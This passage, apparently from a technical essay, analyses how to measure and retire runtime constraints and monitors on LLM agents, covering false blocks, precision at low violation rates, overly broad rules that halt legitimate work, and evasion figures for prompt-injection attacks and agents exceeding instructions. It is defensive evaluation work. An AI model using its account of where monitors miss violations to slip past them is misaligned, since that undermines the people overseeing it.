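| Replaying recorded runs | No pairing refuses nearly all of a tool's calls in successful runs | Rare false blocks and missing rules |
| Generated tests | The code gives the expected answer in the tested cases | Untested cases and the expected answers themselves |
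| Program proof | The code meets its contract for every permitted input | The contract and the facts the code receives |
| Solver check on each call | The call satisfies the translated constraints | The translation and the facts the solver receives |

None of these checks proves that a rule matches the policy's intent, and the basic-economy rule could pass them all. A model that misread the sentence would probably write a test in which a cabin upgrade counts as a violation. It could also write a contract that requires refusing the upgrade, and the verifier would prove that the code satisfies it.

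Finding the mistake takes someone who knows whether the airline sells upgrades to these passengers. In one stage of VeriGuard, a model lists the ambiguities in a request and asks the user to resolve them. An airline could use this stage to settle both the upgrade question and how many changes one "yes" covers before the compiler writes any code. When no user is available, however, VeriGuard picks the most plausible interpretation, so a misreading would go into both the code and the contract.

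## Measuring the fix against the behaviour it disturbs

A constraint can match its policy exactly and still not be worth keeping. Its value depends on how often the agent attempts what the constraint forbids, how much legitimate work it blocks, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Six accounts to keep

An operator should track six figures for each constraint:

| Account | How to find it |
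|---|---|
| Violations stopped | Read the refused calls and label them |
| False blocks | Read the same refusals |
| Violations missed | Read a random sample of the allowed calls |
| Tasks recovered | Run the same tasks with and without the constraint |
| Tasks lost | Use the same pairs of runs |
| Delay | Compare the time per task in those runs |

Missed violations take the most work to find because nothing marks them, and they need to be reported separately from false blocks. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) advises against combining precision and the share of violations caught into one score, because the two errors have different consequences. A false block may waste a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through.

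An operator who times only the check can easily underestimate the delay it adds, because a refused agent often needs extra turns. In the airline runs that *NOMOS* describes, the gate took about 3 microseconds per decision, but the average task took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 seconds without it, though that difference may be due to chance.

### Why precision falls as agents improve

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 writes and 3% of them are violations. A constraint catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate writes. The operator then moves to a better model, which commits a tenth as many violations:

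| Per 1,000 writes | 3% violations | 0.3% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 27 | 2.7 |
| Violations missed | 3 | 0.3 |
| False blocks | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Precision | 58% | 12% |

If π is the share of writes that are violations, r the share of violations caught and f the share of legitimate writes blocked, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The constraint's error rates are the same in both columns. Customers encounter as many false blocks as before, but the benefit has fallen by 90%. A constraint can therefore stop being useful even if nobody changes it. Differences of this size occur between models. In Zhang and colleagues' replays, 24% of one model's airline runs contained a call that their rules would block, compared with 3.5% for another.

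A constraint can be worth keeping despite low precision. With the costs used earlier, $400 for a forbidden cancellation and $15 for a wrongly refused one, the constraint prevents about $1,080 in losses per 1,000 writes at the lower violation rate, while its false blocks cost about $300. It stops paying for itself only when violations fall below about one in 1,200 writes. If a violation costs $50, the constraint prevents $1,350 in losses at the higher rate but only $135 at the lower one, less than its false blocks cost.

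The same arithmetic makes many published results look better than they would in use, because test sets usually contain far more violations than real traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard for production agents and reports results on 2,000 turns, about half of which the guard should block. One configuration caught 95.3% of those and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the rest, for a precision of 96%. If only 1% of turns were violations, the same error rates would give a precision of about 21%. Another configuration caught 98.0% but wrongly blocked 8.2%, so its precision would fall from 92% on the test set to about 11%.

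A detector can catch most violations and still be nearly useless. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, includes a set of pattern rules that caught 86% of the violations but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases. In a test set with 8.1% violations, only 8.9% of the cases the rules flagged were violations, compared with the 8.1% expected from flagging at random. A language model used as a judge reached a precision of about 60% on the same set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) accounts for this problem by reporting precision at a fixed violation rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative only if it misses at most 25% of violations and at least 70% of its alarms are right. A monitor that just meets both limits wrongly flags about 2.8% of harmless cases. However, the 8% comes from the rate of malicious user requests, and agents could misbehave at a quite different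 rate.

Precision also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that did well on a standard measure, scoring a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, and attacks in 2% of runs, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack caught. In that test, 27% of the harmless runs were deliberately difficult. Precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones. An operator whose legitimate traffic is mainly refunds or deletions should expect precision closer to the lower figure, since benign uses of sensitive tools were also the largest group of false alarms for Zheng and colleagues' guard.

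The catch rate varies with the kind of violation too. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of one curated set of violations and 54% of AgentDojo's planted instructions, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both cases. Meta trained the model to recognise harmful content, and an instruction to pay the wrong person may not contain harmful content.

### Small costs add up

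Suppose an agent has ten constraints, each of which wrongly stops 1% of legitimate tasks. If their mistakes are independent, the share of tasks that at least one of them stops is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

If ten constraints each wrongly stopped 1% of otherwise successful tasks, and their mistakes were independent, an agent that would otherwise complete 80% of its tasks would complete about 72%. Their combined error rate would be close to 1% if all ten made their mistakes on the same tasks, and 10% if no two did. To keep the combined rate below 2%, a team would have to hold each constraint's error rate to about 0.2%.

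As an operator adds constraints, the benefits usually grow more slowly than the disruption to legitimate work, because several constraints may stop the same violations. Reddy and colleagues found that their cancellation gate accounted for almost all of the gain from their airline suite. A tenth constraint could block a percentage point of legitimate work without stopping any violation that the other nine miss. The operator should therefore measure what each new constraint adds to the existing set.

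One bad constraint can also disrupt more benign runs than all the others combined. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of benign runs. Adding nine constraints that each fire on 1% of benign runs to such a monitor would raise the share of affected runs only to about 35%, so fixing the monitor would help much more than refining the other nine.

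### How many runs it takes to see a loss

A team might hope to notice these losses in its success rate. Suppose a constraint lowers success from 80% to 78%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If it runs separate samples with and without the constraint, each needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.78 \times 0.22)}{(0.80-0.78)^2} \approx 6{,}500 \text{ runs.}$$

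The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. On the 50 airline tasks, this would take 130 runs of each task per condition, and the result would still describe only those 50 tasks. Evaluations are usually much smaller. *NOMOS* compares sets of rules on the same 50 tasks with five runs each, and the intervals for the differences in single-attempt success are roughly ±5 percentage points.

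Pairing can reduce the number considerably. The team runs each task once with the constraint and once without, from the same starting point, and looks only at tasks whose outcome changes. If the constraint loses a share b of tasks and gains a share c, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

In all three rows below, success falls by 2 points:

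| Lost | Gained | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | about 390 |
| 6% | 4% | about 1,960 |
| 17.6% | 15.6% | about 6,500 |

The last row shows the case where two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, so pairing gains nothing. When pairing does help, it is because a task that is easy or impossible gives the same result in both runs and drops out of the comparison. Random variation makes the results of some of those tasks differ between runs, which keeps them in the comparison.

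This variation can be large. When Sankar and colleagues compared bare denials with feedback, the largest model's outcomes differed on 73 of 278 tasks (26%), which would raise the number of pairs needed to about 5,150. In 51 of those 73 tasks, neither run contained a refusal, and the other 22 split 13 to 9, which is well within chance.

A team can reduce the variation by starting both runs from the same saved state and having the model always choose its most probable next token. Sankar and colleagues did this on DTap, and 82.8% of the pairs they compared had identical transcripts up to the first call LeanGuard would stop. The method isolates the effect of the constraint, although a real customer behaves less predictably.

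Finding false blocks by reading refusals takes much less work than comparing success rates. In the 3% example above, someone who read 46 refusals would find about 19 mistaken ones, while comparing success rates could take 13,000 runs to reveal the problem. Refusals alone don't show how many customers eventually got what they needed, so a team still needs some live runs to see how often the agent recovers.

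A guard that blocks no benign requests in a test may still block some in use. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that stops web users from reaching data they have no right to see. It blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22% on its false-block rate. At 10,000 benign requests a day, a false-block rate of 0.22% would mean 22 wrong refusals. The test requests came from a traffic generator, so the bound applies only to real traffic that resembles the generator's.

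### Two constraints that were too broad

LeanGuard's read-only deployment shows how a constraint can stop attacks by stopping nearly everything. As noted earlier, it cut the success of direct attacks on DTap from 57.9% to 5.9% and success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, but these averages hide large differences between settings:

| Setting | Legitimate tasks, no guard → LeanGuard | Direct attacks, no guard → LeanGuard |
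|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0% | 55.0% → 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Files | 22.2% → 3.0% | none tested |

Every change to data needed a grant naming the exact operation, and sensitive changes also needed a fresh confirmation. The researchers issued grants only for reading, which blocked all changes. Telecom performance did not drop because legitimate telecom tasks rarely need to change data, but a travel agent can't book anything without write access.

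Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks lost, 992 came from the refused patient registrations in the medical setting, and 810 needed some other write that nobody had authorised. The medical setting supplies about half of the legitimate episodes, so its faulty set-up has a big effect on the average, but success on legitimate tasks in the other six settings still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. The zeros in the attack column mean little in travel and finance, because the agent couldn't complete any legitimate tasks there either. If the agent were allowed to make ordinary bookings and trades, legitimate success would presumably recover, and some attacks would probably succeed again.

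The cause was different in *NOMOS*'s tests on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The compiled rule against unknown recipients had the argument mismatch described earlier, so it never refused calls to most of the Slack tools. The repair broadened it to cover any channel, user or link that the user hadn't named:

| Rules | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 19 of 21 |
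| Compiled with conditions written for banking | 18.1% | 6 of 21 |
| Compiled with two more conditions | 14.3% | 12 of 21 |
| The same, with the rule broadened | 0% | 3 of 21 |

Broadening the rule stopped the 15 of 105 attacks that had still succeeded, but it also prevented the agent from doing nine of the 12 tasks it could still do. In a task such as summarising an article that Bob posted, the rule can't distinguish the article's link from an attacker's, because the agent finds both by reading messages.

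More permissions would recover much of LeanGuard's loss, because someone who knows the travel agency's business can list the bookings its agent may make. On Slack, the rule would need a trustworthy source of targets. The workspace's own list of members and channels might serve, but the researchers didn't test that, and an attacker who can join a channel would be on the list. They also found that this kind of rule caused larger losses where legitimate work more often depends on targets the agent discovers by reading: 5 points in travel, 8 in banking, 23 in the office workspace and 76 on Slack. They based this explanation on the same four settings, so it may not predict the loss in a fifth.

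The table also shows that safety and usefulness do not always trade off. The rules compiled with only the banking conditions let through more attacks and blocked more legitimate work than the next set did.

### Accepting a constraint and retiring it

A team can find most of these problems before customers do, in five steps:

1. Replay the constraint over recorded runs and label what it would have refused.
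2. Run it in log-only mode, where it records its verdicts on live traffic but blocks nothing.
3. Enforce it on legitimate tasks that nobody looked at while writing it.
4. Audit each rule separately.
5. Name an owner, a review date and a condition for removal.

Before seeing any results, the team should decide which numbers would lead it to reject the constraint. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the trial produces.

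Replaying old logs comes first because it needs no new runs, though it can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. A log-only trial has the same limit but adds current traffic, which can differ from old logs in unexpected ways. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial in a production agent system. One check looked for repeated boilerplate, a sign that the agent had invented its content. On its first live run, it fired on a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources share, a mistake that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the check the same day and reran their earlier tests. Nothing fired during the next 26 days.

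That trial proved useful on its first day, but the 26 quiet days are only limited evidence that the check is reliable. By the same method that gives *BACGUARD*'s bound, the check could still misfire on as many as 13% of days. No violation occurred in that period, so the trial did not show whether the check would catch one. For a constraint on large payments, where logging a violation without stopping it would be too dangerous, a team could instead enforce the constraint from the start and have a person review each refusal.

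The legitimate tasks for the third step should include some that closely resemble forbidden actions, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* applies this idea to guards that refuse a write if a record has changed since the agent read it. Its paired scenarios separate changes that make the write wrong from changes that don't matter, because a guard that refuses after every change would block the write in both cases. The tasks should also be varied. When *BACGUARD*'s developers drove a real browser through their test sites, the browser reached addresses that their synthetic requests had never included.

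An overall score can hide a bad rule, as it did with the airline's baggage gate. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a similar case, a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the record of the run looks wrong. Of the answers that one layer of the monitor withheld, 85% were wrong, compared with 24% for another layer. Because 56% of all answers were wrong, withholding answers at random would have worked better than the second layer. The second layer searched for numbers and was matching list numbering and parts of dates.

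The auditor should check refusals against the policy, not against another set of rules. *NOMOS* compared 228 airline refusals with its own hand-written rules and found that every refusal matched the rules, including the mistaken refusals of basic-economy upgrades.

Reviews should follow any change to the model, the tools or the policy. The monitor above had some value on the first set of runs, but on three other models its choices were no better than random. On one of those models, the answers the monitor let through were right 29.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the unmonitored agent.

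Refused calls show what the agent attempts, so an operator can estimate the violation rate without switching the constraint off. If refusals stop, the model may have improved or the rule may have broken, as the Slack rule did when it checked for an argument that wasn't there. Sending a deliberate violation in a test environment shows which happened. If the rule works but its false blocks do more harm than the violations it stops would, the team can return it to log-only mode for a few weeks before deleting it. The log will still record what the rule would have blocked, and the team can turn blocking back on by changing one setting. A rule that never blocks wrongly and runs in microseconds can stay.

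### When a costly constraint is still justified

The case for keeping a constraint that disrupts useful behaviour is strongest when the harm it prevents is large and permanent. Nobody can undo the publication of medical records, whereas a failed booking delays a customer until a person can complete it. An ordinary month's violation rate is also a poor guide to future risk when attackers are involved, because they can raise it whenever they find a method that works. A team that removed a payment rule after a quiet year might discover the next attack only after a fraudulent payment had gone through.

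However, the broadened rule will block legitimate tasks even if no attack ever comes. Suppose one Slack task in 1,000 contains an attack. In a million tasks, the broadened rule would stop about 143 more attacks than the narrower one but cause about 428,000 more legitimate tasks to fail, or about 3,000 for each extra attack stopped. That trade-off is hard to defend for an assistant that summarises posts. It might be acceptable in a workspace that holds customers' passwords, but the company would probably do better not to deploy the assistant there.

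Users may also switch off an inconvenient constraint and lose its protection. Anthropic describes this problem with its coding agent. Isolating the agent's tools in a sandbox is safe but requires new configuration for each capability, and permission prompts tire people out, so some users choose a flag that disables every prompt.

The company's auto mode is a compromise between these. Its first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's results. Adding the second stage changed those rates to 0.4% and 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. If one call in 1,000 is an overreach, about 17% of the full system's blocks would be correct, compared with about 1% for the first stage alone.

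Whether that was the right choice depends on what users would otherwise do. Missing 17% of these actions looks poor compared with a careful person who reads every prompt, but with the prompts disabled, nothing would stop any of them. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including an analysis of production sessions. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and its published figures cover blocked and missed actions more than how many users' tasks failed because of a block.

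A constraint that disrupts a lot of useful behaviour is easier to defend if it is temporary and someone is working on a narrower replacement. Anthropic treated Fable 5's broad biology block this way and narrowed it about two months after the release.
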